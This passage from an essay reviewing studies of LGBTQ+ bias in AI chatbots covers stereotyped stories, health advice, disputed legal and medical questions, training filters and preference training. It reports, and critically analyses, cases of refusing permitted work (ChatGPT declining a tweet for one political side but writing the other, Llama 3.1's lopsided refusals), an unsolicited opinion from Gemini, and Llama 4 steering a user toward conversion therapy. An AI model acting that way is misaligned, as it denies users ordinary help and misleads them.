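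The instructions did not allow a coin toss, which would have been the fairest answer to many of these prompts. A real scheduling system would also have more information than a name and an age. The experiment is evidence that a model's stated principles don't predict its choices. It is weaker evidence of how often patients will actually lose their place in a queue.

### Stories and social perceptions

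Stereotypes are easier to see in fiction, because the model has to invent a whole person from a single label. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) first asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups. The models, tested in August 2024, were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a small Llama 2. The study used a social psychology framework that describes stereotypes by warmth (such as friendliness or sincerity) and competence (such as capability or confidence).

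People rated women highest for warmth, men highest for competence, and non-binary people low on both. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated the groups in a similar pattern but more favorably overall, while Gemini's pattern differed. When asked for words that describe how others see non-binary people, human participants often chose "confused", "weird" and "brave". GPT-3.5 tended to choose "inclusive", "diverse" and "empathetic", perhaps because its post-training had discouraged insults.

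The models gave these ratings in answer to a question about society's views, and a correct answer has to include prejudice where it exists, so the ratings don't prove that the models are biased. The stories are more relevant because nobody had asked for society's views. In one, villagers condemned a bisexual character as "a deviant, a threat to the village's morals". In another, "whispers and sideways glances" followed a non-binary person. All three models often used words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", for non-binary, bisexual and lesbian characters.

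The conflict in these stories kept coming from the character's identity, whereas a man in one story learned to climb rocks. Hardship alone would not be a stereotype, since stories need conflict. A writer who wants a lesbian detective would have to remove a theme they hadn't requested. Ostrow and Lopez switched off the safety settings because Gemini had refused about a third of the prompts, so users of the ordinary products may have seen fewer stories. Prompts that were not blocked with the settings on produced much the same results.

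### Useful information or stereotype?

*HIV Stigma Exists*, an early comparison of HIV advice from ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0, treated the mention of stigma as a sign of progress. Researchers told each version "I think I have HIV" and asked what to do, stating one of 14 racial, sexual or gender identities, or none. They repeated each prompt ten times per version. In 150 answers, ChatGPT 3.5 mentioned stigma once and never mentioned discrimination, while ChatGPT 4.0 referred to stigma 47 times and discrimination 18 times.

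Callihoo and colleagues might have counted some of those 47 references as faults, because the users had not brought up stigma. Neither group is obviously wrong. Fear of being judged keeps people away from HIV tests, so reassurance may help someone who thinks they are infected, though it would make no sense in an answer about a sprained ankle.

Ignoring identity altogether is not a good solution either. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that bias research has focused too much on treating groups identically, when it is sometimes right to recognise a difference between them. Models do badly on tasks that require this. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that they may be able to recognise relevant differences but instead answer the easier question of whether they are treating everyone the same. Training a chatbot to disregard "gay" might fix its answer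 about the cold but make it even less likely to mention doxycycline.

Callihoo and colleagues suggest that a stated identity should affect an answer only when it is clearly relevant to the user's concern. One way to apply this is to ask whether the identity changes what the person should know or do about their question, and whether someone can explain why. The table applies this test to answers from several of the studies.

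| Person and question | What the chatbot did | Does identity bear on the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender person who may have HIV | Raised possible interactions between HIV drugs and hormones | Yes, if the person takes hormones |
| White person who may have HIV | Explained that being white does not affect the risk | No, but the remark is harmless |
| Gay man with a cold | Brought up sexually transmitted infections | No |
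| Bisexual man after sex without a condom | Left out doxycycline | Yes, so the omission is the fault |
| Gay man who can no longer laugh | Blamed social pressure on gay men | Possibly, but the chatbot can't know |

The last case is the hardest because LGBTQ+ young people do have higher rates of depression. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* (Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to stigma, rejection and having to hide, so social pressure is a real possibility. People also don't usually mention facts they consider irrelevant, so a considerate listener might assume that a man who begins with "I am gay" thinks it matters. But the same reasoning applies to "I identify as straight", which ChatGPT nearly always ignored.

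A therapist would probably ask him whether being gay has anything to do with how he feels. A chatbot could answer his question about laughter first, then ask the same thing. This allows for the possibility that being gay is relevant without telling him what his life is like.

Another of Chang and colleagues' cases involves an asexual patient with low libido. This may be part of who the patient is, but with low mood and weight gain it could also be a symptom of depression or an underactive thyroid. An answer that attributes the low libido entirely to asexuality could lead to a missed illness, while one that ignores the patient's asexuality could lead to treatment for something that doesn't bother them.

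Researchers can make the test stricter by deciding whether identity is relevant before they see any answers. Chang and colleagues did this when they sorted their prompts by whether identity should affect the patient's care. Callihoo and colleagues judged relevance while reading the answers, so a coder's expectations could more easily influence the result. Even a decision made in advance depends on medical knowledge, and experts may disagree about it.

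### What users report

The people these answers describe don't all want the same thing. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men about stories that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in February 2024. The characters bought a car, went through college or applied for jobs, and the prompts described each one as a man, a woman, a non-binary person or just a person.

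ChatGPT often gave non-binary characters problems that came from their gender, such as misgendering, while male characters worried about unemployment. In one story, it described a car's ability to meet diverse needs as "a reflection of their fluid identity". One of the female participants objected that non-binary people are "not a mythical creature". A non-binary participant found the job story offensive because it reduced a person to a struggle. Two of the male participants saw nothing wrong with the stories about non-binary characters.

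Some non-binary participants liked the lack of assumptions about gender in the stories from neutral prompts, but others felt left out. ChatGPT had, however, used "she" or "he" in 37 of the 40 stories about "a person". Participants suggested that ChatGPT write about every gender in equal depth and ask clarifying questions. The interviewers asked directly whether the stories made assumptions or could cause offence, which probably drew more criticism than ordinary use would.

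In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined why people use chatbots for advice about health and relationships. They surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, online in August and September 2026. Several turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a therapist, had not told anyone about their identity, or knew nobody who would understand. A lesbian in a rural, religious area expected better information from an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than from the people around her.

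Few participants gave bias as a reason to avoid chatbots. They complained more about flattery, and one worried that a chatbot which "only tells you what you want to hear" could lead people into danger. Participants may well be right that a chatbot is kinder than their neighbours, but they cannot check whether it is impartial, because they see only the answer to their own prompt. The models in the queue experiment also sounded impartial when asked.

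Across 15 situations, LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than the other participants to have used a chatbot. This gap is uncertain, because the comparison group had only 13 people and the 95 percent interval runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely. Within the LGBTQ+ group, a third of the transgender participants felt positive about chatbots, compared with 72.5 percent of the rest.

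Privacy drew people who had not come out to chatbots, which seemed safer than a friend. But one transgender man would not discuss his gender with a chatbot because he feared the government might be tracking transgender people. Someone who hides their identity for this reason avoids the stereotyped answers but also misses advice that depends on that identity, such as the advice about hormones and HIV drugs.

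Shekarchi and colleagues found only 12 studies with direct evidence from LGBTQ+ young people, and not all of those were about chatbots. The young people valued the anonymity but often got generic replies. In one of the studies, based on Reddit posts by queer youth, language models' replies were more supportive than human commenters' but lacked empathy and personal detail. So a chatbot that never mentions identity would not satisfy these users either. One genderqueer participant in Hobbs and colleagues' survey liked her chatbot because it had information about her history.

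## Answers to politically disputed questions about sex and gender

People who ask chatbots about their health and relationships also ask about the laws and arguments that affect them. A parent might ask which toilets a school can tell a transgender child to use, and a voter might ask whether transgender women should compete in women's sports. Some critics want more "sociopolitical sensitivity" in the answers, but this request is vague unless they specify what a chatbot should do differently.

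### What a sensitive answer would include

At a minimum, a chatbot's answers should take account of the law and the dangers where the user lives. More than 60 countries criminalise same-sex relationships, according to *Build for Everyone*, a 2026 report by the US LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD. Advising a man to tell colleagues about his boyfriend could be harmless in one country and lead to his arrest in another. If it is unclear where the user lives, the chatbot can ask, or at least name the country whose law it is describing.

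It should also separate facts from values, since most of these disputes involve both.

| Question | What evidence or law can answer | What depends on values |
|---|---|---|
| Should transgender women compete in women's sports? | How much physical advantage remains after they lower their testosterone, sport by sport | How to weigh fairness, safety and inclusion |
| Should doctors prescribe puberty blockers to minors? | What studies have found, and how reliable they are | How much uncertainty to accept, and who should decide |
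| Who should use women's toilets? | What the law says, and how often assaults happen under different rules | How to weigh one person's privacy against another's |
| What is a woman? | How people, laws and medical texts use the word | Which definition to adopt for a given purpose |

The evidence in the middle column is often incomplete. A chatbot can say so, and readers learn more from "the studies are small and their results conflict" than from "opinions differ".

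It is harder to describe each side in terms its own supporters would accept. Someone who thinks that sex defines "woman" will usually deny wanting transgender people to disappear, and someone who thinks that gender identity defines it will deny that biology is imaginary. ChatGPT failed both groups in June 2025, when journalists asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, to list the advantages and disadvantages of transphobia, as described in PinkNews' *We asked seven AI tools to list ‘pros and cons’ of transphobia* (2025). One of ChatGPT's "pros" was that transphobia simplifies policies on sports, prisons and toilets. This credits prejudice with benefits and treats single-sex policies as prejudice, although their supporters defend them on grounds of fairness or privacy. The question invited the mistake, but ChatGPT could have pointed out that holding a view about sports rules differs from being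 hostile to a group.

### QueerAF's 504 answers

*Revealed* (Parsons, 2026) reports how three chatbots answered questions about transgender people in an investigation by QueerAF, a non-profit British publisher of LGBTQ+ news. Chloe Turner, who researches disinformation about transgender people, put 168 questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and received 504 answers. The questions drew on a survey of readers and covered history, safety, policy, healthcare, personal experience and politics. Ninety-four percent of the answers contained at least one legal or medical term, such as "Equality Act", "National Health Service" (NHS) or the language of diagnosis.

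Turner concludes that the chatbots' "neutral middle" is not neutral, because it treats transgender people's lives as a matter for doctors and courts to judge and ignores what transgender people themselves know. In Turner's view, an answer can cite real reports and rulings and still give a distorted picture. For example, all three chatbots explained why some people are transgender by listing several kinds of factors, with biology first. Parsons objects that science can't neatly answer that question.

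But an answer needs only one legal or medical term to be counted, so a single mention of the NHS counts as much as a page of diagnostic criteria. If one sentence in eight contained such a term, about 93 percent of answers with 20 sentences would contain at least one, even if most of the text was about something else.

The choice of questions also raised the figure. When QueerAF invited readers to take part, Wareham, who writes its newsletter, said the team particularly wanted to know whether chatbots give accurate information about transgender people's rights. It is hard to explain rights without mentioning a law, or waiting lists for treatment without mentioning the NHS. Someone who asks why some people are transgender is asking for a cause, so the reply may naturally use the word "biological".

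QueerAF's case is stronger when the user asked about something else. According to QueerAF's *In the ‘room of one’ that AI chats create* (2026), a user who asks what "non-binary" means might get a paragraph on the legal definition of biological sex. That would be a poor answer by almost any standard. A count of such irrelevant passages would be more informative than the 94 percent figure.

A comparison group would also help. The researchers could ask similar questions about women, disabled people or Muslims in Britain and count legal and medical terms in the same way. If those answers scored 90 percent, the result for transgender people would be unremarkable. *Unequal Voices* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, using prompts that mention a queer identity, a non-queer identity or no identity. The queer prompts drew a disproportionate amount of material about identity, including discrimination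 and misgendering. When the prompts asked for recommendations, however, the responses for all three groups shared many topics.

In QueerAF's study, the researchers rated four in five of the 504 chatbot answers fully accurate, but found something they considered acutely harmful in about a third. They had expected worse results, particularly for questions such as "Are trans people a danger to society?" Readers with other views might classify some of the answers differently.

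The Cass Review, led by the paediatrician Hilary Cass, examined the NHS's gender services for children in England and concluded in 2024 that the evidence for puberty blockers and hormones in minors was weak. QueerAF's *Understand the LGBTQIA+ news* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the chatbot answers with legal or medical terms relied on the review, and that only a handful of those mentioned that anyone disputes it. This criticism is fair, because transgender organisations and some researchers reject the review's conclusions. But QueerAF calls the review "widely discredited", although NHS England has acted on its recommendations. An answer that adopted this description would be as incomplete as one that left out the criticism of the review.

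QueerAF also objects to an answer from Claude about how much risk transgender women pose to other women in public toilets. Claude called the physical risk "statistically negligible", then added that access to toilets was still highly contested and summarised the arguments of campaign groups on both sides. QueerAF thinks the statistics had already disproved one side. The statistics may disprove the claim about assaults, although a careful reader would want to know which studies Claude meant. They can't disprove an argument about privacy, which doesn't depend on the number of assaults. But the user had asked only about risk, so Claude could have left out the wider dispute.

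### The For Women Scotland ruling

Turner is right that the law takes up a lot of space in these answers, but users in the UK need to know it. The Supreme Court's April 2025 decision in For Women Scotland is a good test of chatbot answers, because a small change in wording can make a summary of it wrong.

The case began with a Scottish law that aimed to have women hold half of the non-executive seats on public boards. The Scottish government's guidance counted a transgender woman as a woman if she had a gender recognition certificate, a document that changes a person's legal sex for many purposes. The campaign group For Women Scotland challenged the guidance. Scottish judges sided with the government, but the Supreme Court unanimously overruled them. It read "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 as biological sex, so a certificate doesn't change a person's sex under that Act.

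Under the law on certificates, they apply "for all purposes", but other legislation can make exceptions. The judges decided that the Equality Act had to be an exception, because parts of it would not otherwise make sense. For example, the Act protects women from discrimination over pregnancy. If a certificate changed a person's sex under the Act, a pregnant transgender man who had one would lose that protection. Certificates are also confidential, so a service for women would have had to treat transgender women with and without certificates differently, without being able to find out who had one.

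A chatbot could easily exaggerate this ruling. The court interpreted one Act and said that it was not its role to settle the public argument about what "woman" means. Gender recognition certificates still exist, and holders can still get a new birth certificate. Transgender people are still protected against discrimination over gender reassignment, and a transgender woman can claim sex discrimination if an employer treats her badly because he believes she is female. The common descriptions "The Supreme Court ruled that transgender women are not women" and "transgender people have lost their legal protection" are both inaccurate.

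A chatbot whose training text ends before April 2025 could make the opposite mistake and say that a certificate changes a person's sex under the Act, as the Scottish courts held in 2023. Guidance on what the ruling means for toilets, hospital wards and sports clubs came later, so on those questions a chatbot should search for the current position and give its date.

Someone who has been told the law correctly still has to decide how to respond to it. One of the invented users in the QueerAF investigation was Maureen, an English mother whose child had just come out as transgender. The school had said the child must use either the toilets for the sex recorded at birth or a separate individual toilet. Gemini told Maureen that this was "completely normal" and suggested she make sure the alternative was practical instead of objecting to the rule.

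Whether many schools have such a rule is a factual question, but whether to object is Maureen's decision, and Gemini gave her an opinion on that without being asked. A matched prompt could show whether it was deferring to schools or favoring one policy. The school in that prompt would let pupils choose their toilets according to gender identity, and a mother who disliked the policy would ask whether it was normal. Telling her not to object either would indicate deference to schools, while encouraging her to complain would indicate that Gemini favored one policy.

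QueerAF points out that nobody else sees an answer like Maureen's. Readers can complain about a misleading newspaper article and sometimes get it corrected, but a chatbot's mistake in a private conversation may never become known.

### Hostility that some readers miss

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, considered the main problem to be hostility that a casual reader would not notice. In late 2023, they asked ChatGPT and Llama 825 questions about transgender people taken from Quora, a public question-and-answer site. They used real questions so that academics' wording would not affect the results.

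Most chatbot answers to questions about trans issues were supportive, even though most of the questions expressed hostile views, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you* (2026). About 12 percent of the answers were openly transphobic. The chatbots handled simple requests well, such as how to use "they" for one person, but did worse on complicated questions, especially medical ones. In one case, a model presented itself as a 60-year-old Black woman and gave a transphobic reply that seemed unrelated to the question.

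The researchers judged the answers using their own knowledge of transgender communities, and they often disagreed. Cisgender members of the team sometimes missed hostility that transgender members noticed, and the transgender members did not always agree with each other. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that evaluating such answers requires people with direct experience. This is plausible, since an outsider may not recognise a phrase that hostile campaigns often use. But the disagreement also makes the results hard to check. If one reader finds an answer insulting and another finds it harmless, the second may have missed an insult, or the first may have a lower threshold for what counts as insulting.

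Co-author Michael Ann DeVito (not the De Vito of the HIV study) thinks subtle hostility matters because many Quora users have not made up their minds. She told Northeastern University that chatbots could lead well-meaning people towards more transphobic opinions. A randomised experiment could test this by measuring people's attitudes before and after they read the answers. It would also show whether the passages that only some team members noticed affect ordinary readers.

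DeVito also criticises chatbots for giving the "false impression that this is an issue with multiple sides" when the science is settled. Her main example is that people are overwhelmingly satisfied with gender-affirming procedures. If a chatbot cites that evidence and then adds that the user has a right to disagree, it treats a fact as an opinion. But the issue includes several questions, and high satisfaction among people who chose a procedure doesn't establish how well puberty blockers work in minors, which the Cass Review examined. It also has no bearing on who should play in which sports league.

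### Answers that change with the user's country or religion

Even a chatbot with a consistent view may express it differently to different people. In *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) tested this in February 2024 with ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. They wrote eight hostile statements, including "I am of the view that being gay is a sin" and one opposing equal rights for gay people. They entered each statement by itself and after each of four introductions, in which the user claimed to live in Russia or Saudi Arabia, or to be an Orthodox Christian or a conservative Muslim. Repeating each version ten times produced 400 answers per chatbot.

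The researchers then sorted the text by how much it supported LGBTQ+ people. "Explicit support" means passages in which the chatbot supported them in its own voice, for example by stating that homosexuality is a natural variation. The table gives explicit support as a share of all words. Words per answer are calculated from the published totals.

| User's stated background | ChatGPT: share | ChatGPT: words per answer | Bard: share | Bard: words per answer |
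|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 24 | 53.7% | 71 |
| Conservative Muslim | 7.5% | 13 | 28.4% | 47 |
| Orthodox Christian | 7.8% | 13 | 27.8% | 62 |
| Lives in Saudi Arabia | 9.3% | 15 | 52.9% | 98 |
| Lives in Russia | 11.0% | 18 | 53.8% | 121 |

Both chatbots gave less explicit support when users mentioned a religion, but only ChatGPT did so when they mentioned a country. When users mentioned Russia or Saudi Arabia, the percentage of explicit support in Bard's answers hardly changed, but the answers got longer, so these users read more supportive text than users who gave no background. Neither chatbot started to agree with the hostile statements, and passages that explicitly backed them never exceeded 2 percent of the words. Background information and remarks that opinions vary mostly replaced the lost support.

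The two chatbots also argued differently. When prompts included no background, Bard devoted about 20 percent of its text to arguments from human rights and dignity, and ChatGPT about 4 percent. ChatGPT tended instead to recommend respect for diverse opinions, even when the researchers informally tried statements in favor of LGBTQ+ rights. The recommendation was therefore probably a stock phrase from post-training rather than a concession to hostile users.

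Vicsek and colleagues judge the answers by universal human rights, and they regard a drop in support as a risk to minorities in less tolerant societies. Someone could accept that standard and still treat a political demand, such as "Gay people should not have equal rights", differently from a religious claim, such as "Being gay is a sin". When an Orthodox Christian raises the religious claim, a reply may reasonably spend more words on what Orthodox Christians believe, including where they disagree. The published percentages combine all eight statements, so readers can't tell from them whether the chatbots made this distinction.

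The users in this experiment were all hostile. A gay man in Saudi Arabia would need different information, including a warning that his messages could put him in danger, so a chatbot that treated everyone alike regardless of location would fail him. It should tell him the law in his country, but its answer on whether he deserves equal rights arguably should be the same everywhere.

Both chatbots are now obsolete, but developers still face the same choice. In a January 2024 interview quoted by Vicsek and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said future models would probably adapt more to users' values and countries. He ruled out a model endorsing the killing of gay people, but thought it should be able to express some views about gay people that he disagreed with.

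### The conversion therapy case

Conversion therapy is an attempt to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. GLAAD notes that every major US medical and mental health organisation has condemned it, and a United Nations expert has said that it can amount to torture. Asking about it is therefore one of the clearer tests of whether a chatbot presents a discredited treatment as one side of a debate.

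In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4, would be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". GLAAD then asked the model for help with "unwanted same-sex attraction". Both people who sell conversion therapy and people struggling with their sexuality use this phrase.

Jenni Olson of GLAAD described the conversation to Hendrix (2026), in *GLAAD Maps Where AI Fails LGBTQ People and How to Fix It*. The first reply warned that conversion therapy is harmful and suggested supportive organisations, but the second and third pointed to conversion therapy and to a group for people who want to stop being gay. According to GLAAD, the model wrote that for specific therapeutic approaches, "some individuals explore: Conversion therapy".

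GLAAD is a campaigning organisation and has described only this one conversation, so we can't tell how often Llama 4 gave such replies. Olson said GLAAD did not know whether it still does. But the case shows that a test with a single question can miss a serious fault, since the model would have passed on its first reply. A user who keeps asking about the same thing may seem to want a different answer.

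Meta's own policies prohibit content that promotes conversion therapy. GLAAD blames the reply on trying to present both sides, which it thinks gives junk science the same status as established research. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the conversation doesn't prove that the new policy caused the reply. The reply was wrong on medical grounds, which someone could accept even if they disagreed with GLAAD about almost everything else.

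Evidence can't settle every choice a user faces. A religious man may decide not to have relationships with men, and a chatbot can respect this while telling him that therapy is unlikely to change his attraction and may harm him. There is also more disagreement about gender identity. Some opponents of conversion therapy bans worry that the bans would cover ordinary counselling in which a young person explores why they feel distressed. A chatbot can explain this dispute without recommending conversion therapy.

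QueerAF's *AI was set up to fail LGBTQIA+ people* (2026) criticizes chatbots for still explaining why people receive conversion therapy and whom to contact, even though they now call it a pseudoscience. A parent or a journalist might need to know why people seek conversion therapy, but giving out contact details for someone who provides it would be much harder to defend.

### The opposite complaint

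Other critics think that chatbots impose the vocabulary of gender identity and treat the view that sex defines "woman" as prejudice. The Daily Wire's complaint about women's sports is one example. Another is a test by Gays Against Groomers, a US group that opposes medical transition for minors. According to The Advocate, the group asked ChatGPT for a tweet condemning gender-affirming care for minors. ChatGPT refused, saying it could not "create content that promotes harm", but it wrote a tweet supporting such care.

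This is a single exchange, posted by a group with an interest in the result. Still, the two prompts seem to have differed only in the political position requested, making them a simple matched pair. More than 20 US states have banned some of this care for minors, so the group was asking for an ordinary political message. A chatbot that writes such messages for only one side is not neutral in the usual sense.

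ChatGPT justified its refusal by saying that the care has been shown to improve the well-being of transgender people. The refusal would be easier to defend if this were as well established for minors as the benefits of vaccines, but the Cass Review concluded that it is not. Someone who rejects that conclusion could still write the tweet for the other side as an exercise, as school debaters do.

Some of the best evidence for this complaint comes from researchers who were looking for the opposite problem. Scheuerman and colleagues found that hostile questions mostly got supportive answers, and Bard told Vicsek's invented users "I cannot concur with your perspective." These replies at least partly reassured the researchers, but a conservative user could cite them as proof that chatbots argue with conservatives. Vicsek and colleagues also mention early accusations that ChatGPT was "woke", and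 a 2024 uproar over a Gemini answer suggesting that misgendering someone could be worse than an apocalyptic event. They cite Rozado, who found both chatbots in their study more left-leaning than some others, such as Grok.

A chatbot can give an answer that supports transgender people without imposing a definition of "woman". GPT-4o rejected prejudice against transgender people when Hirsch and colleagues asked about it directly, and most people who define "woman" by sex would presumably reject it too. Their complaint is about who is classified as a woman, so a fair test would have to ask about that.

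Researchers could ask a chatbot to explain why Gribble and colleagues want to keep the older meaning of "woman", and why their opponents don't. Supporters of each view would then say whether they recognised their position in the answer. The researchers could also repeatedly request equally persuasive texts for both sides and count the refusals and warnings. If only one side's texts came with warnings about possible harm, the critics would have much better evidence of bias than a screenshot.

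The complaint may fit older chatbots better than current ones. In October 2026, QueerAF criticised chatbots for putting transphobic and progressive views side by side. Claude's answer about toilets included the arguments of For Women Scotland and Sex Matters, another group that defines women by sex. This evidence is only a general impression and one answer, but it doesn't suggest that these chatbots treat defining women by sex as too prejudiced to mention. However, a chatbot can mention a view and still use its opponents' vocabulary throughout.

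### Can the wording be neutral?

Some terms imply a position on the dispute. "Gender-affirming care" implies that the treatment confirms something true about the patient, and "mutilation", which some opponents use, implies an injury. A chatbot can often avoid both by naming the treatment, such as puberty blockers, hormones or surgery. This is also more informative, because the evidence differs for each. Similarly, "sex recorded at birth" describes what is on the birth certificate without suggesting a theory of how that sex was determined, as "assigned" and "observed" each do.

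Some disputed words have no substitute that both sides accept. A sentence about a transgender woman usually needs a pronoun, and either "she" or "he" will strike some readers as a political statement. The word "women" raises the same problem in a question about women's sports. In these cases, a chatbot can say whose definition it is using. For example, "Under the Equality Act, 'woman' means a biological woman" is accurate whether or not the reader agrees with the Act.

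Scheuerman and colleagues recommend that developers abandon "value-neutral" approaches, arguing that giving all sides a hearing validates transphobia. GLAAD's president, Sarah Kate Ellis, writes in *Build for Everyone* that neutrality is "no longer an option". Both are responding to a real problem. People rarely want a balanced discussion of whether they deserve respect, and few would want a chatbot to present racism as one of two reasonable positions. A chatbot that treats every question about transgender people as a controversy can make their existence seem controversial.

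It is hard to decide which views to treat this way. The argument is persuasive for false factual claims and contempt towards a group, but weaker for sports rules or the definition of "woman", on which courts, governments and large parts of the public disagree with GLAAD. Someone would have to choose the correct side for hundreds of millions of users, and the US government's rules on AI neutrality suggest that it might not be the side GLAAD prefers.

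DeVito's point about undecided readers applies both to hostile answers and to answers that promote a company's own position on questions that evidence can't settle. In a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, which Vicsek and colleagues cite, conversations with GPT-3 changed people's views on climate change and Black Lives Matter. If chatbots have this kind of influence, both kinds of answers are more dangerous.

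## What training contributes and what retraining changes

Much of the health text that developers can collect from the web uses sexed words. *Gender-Inclusive Language in Public-Facing Labor and Delivery Web Pages* (Isaac, Dawes and colleagues, 2025) examined the maternity pages of 189 hospitals in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut in the winter of 2022–23. It found "mom" or "mother" at 166 hospitals and "woman" or "women" at 94, and counted only 12 hospitals as inclusive.

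Eleven of the 12 passed because they addressed the reader as "you", which the researchers think may have been a coincidence. The twelfth passed because it mentioned same-sex couples, although it also used "woman" or "women". Readers who share Gribble and colleagues' view would find nothing wrong with the other 177. A model trained on pages like these will tend to write "mother", but a chatbot could easily say "you" instead, since it is already talking to one person.

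### What filters remove

Before training, developers run filters to delete pages that look abusive, sexual or badly written, but these filters can also delete ordinary writing by and about LGBTQ+ people. The makers of C4, the web text used to train Google's T5 model, deleted every page that contained any word from a list originally made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that this step removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. The list includes the word "sex", so the filter would delete a page explaining how HIV passes between partners during sex, or how sex differs from gender identity. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 percent belonged to groups of pages with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

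Terms for sexual orientation were more likely to get a page deleted than terms for race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a small sample of deleted pages, they judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

So most of these pages were probably the kind the filter was meant to catch. Deleting them may have helped, because a model trained on text where "lesbian" appears mostly in pornography is likely to sexualise the word. Dodge and colleagues recommend against word lists, but they did not compare models trained with and without the filter, so they could not tell how it affected answers.

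*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit of four filters and three guardrails, included the same word list. Guardrails are programs that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs while people use it. The table gives the percentage of sentences that each system flagged, for five of the seven.

| System | When developers use it | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
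|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | Before training | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase slur list | Before training | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-Guard | During use | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | During use | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | During use | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These figures are easy to misread because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group, and the filters together flag 100 about cisgender people and 50 about transgender people. If the word list flags 48 of those 100 and 38 of those 50, its rate is 48 percent for cisgender people and 76 percent for transgender people, even though it flagged fewer sentences about transgender people. The audit is good evidence that the systems treat flagged sentences differently, but it doesn't establish how much ordinary writing about transgender people they remove.

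Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. One such sentence described fictional characters as "a blonde baby dyke and the African-American drag queen". The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so the error rate for all flagged text is probably lower. Still, Ramesh and colleagues, cited in *SLAyiNG* (2025), found that English word lists for content moderation don't distinguish insulting queer terms from harmless ones.

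Other filters can have the opposite effect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) report in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that the C4 list removed 4.2 percent of sentences naming Western women and 2.3 percent of those naming Western men. A filter that judged pages by their resemblance to a collection of supposedly good web text removed 33.1 percent and 44.6 percent, respectively. They did not calculate these figures for LGBTQ+ people.

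### What post-training adds and hides

After training a model on sample answers, developers often use preference training, in which raters choose the better of two answers and the model learns to make the chosen one more likely. If raters prefer a friendly answer that contains a stereotype, the model can learn the stereotype along with the friendliness.

In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024) compared four Llama and Pythia models at different stages of this process. They gave the models openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and used a classifier to label the continuations as positive, neutral or negative about the person. The table shows the percentage of continuations that were negative for transgender and non-binary identities, minus the percentage for binary ones.

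| Model | Pretraining only | Plus sample answers | Plus preferences | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

After both stages of training, the gap grew in three of the four models and more than tripled in Llama 13B. Preference training alone clearly reduced the gap in the two Pythia models but more than doubled it in Llama 13B. The same training recipe therefore had different effects on different starting models.

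The researchers also checked which stigmatising sentences preference training had made more likely, using the log ratio of each sentence's probability after training to its probability before. They compared 15,600 pairs, each with one sentence about a transgender or non-binary identity and one about a binary identity. In Llama 13B with both training stages, the ratio was higher for the transgender or non-binary sentence in 91.5 percent of pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, it was higher in 50.7 percent, about what chance would produce.

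The preference data is one possible source of the bias. A search for terms such as "transgender" found 1,043 examples in the set drawn from Reddit, 250 in another and 12 in a third. Some of the Reddit examples were debates about transgender athletes. Other examples contained insults to teach the model to refuse them, but the model could learn the insults instead if a later stage of training used the text without the contrast between preferred and rejected answers. Ovalle and colleagues did not test this explanation by removing the examples.

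The classifier's "negative" label also applies to text that isn't hostile. Before preference training, Llama 13B continued one sentence about a proud bigender person with a remark about transition being slow. Afterwards, it wrote that the person was "living a lie" and feared being fired. "Living a lie" is insulting, but the fear of losing a job could belong in a sympathetic story. As in Ostrow and Lopez's stories, the fault is partly that the model keeps writing about hardship.

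Refusals can hide unequal treatment from a test. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Researchers often discard refusals before they measure bias. When Kashif and colleagues kept them, the scoring tools that could distinguish between answers mostly rated refusals as unbiased, so the group refused more often looked better treated. A chatbot that refused to discuss gay users' health could pass a test for biased wording for the same reason.

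Hafner argues that post-training may also hide stereotypes without removing them, and Hirsch and colleagues' results fit this. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) looked for a similar pattern in 450,000 texts about women and men from 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Sexual violence was common in GPT-2's texts about women and had disappeared by GPT-4. But the variety of topics in texts about women fell from 91% to 58% of the variety in texts about men.

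Wyer and colleagues conclude that the discrimination changed form. This seems partly right, but some of the lost variety may have been the abusive topics, and a narrow range of compliments is much less harmful than sexual violence. OpenAI also changed the training text and model size between versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

### WinoQueer and its neutral point

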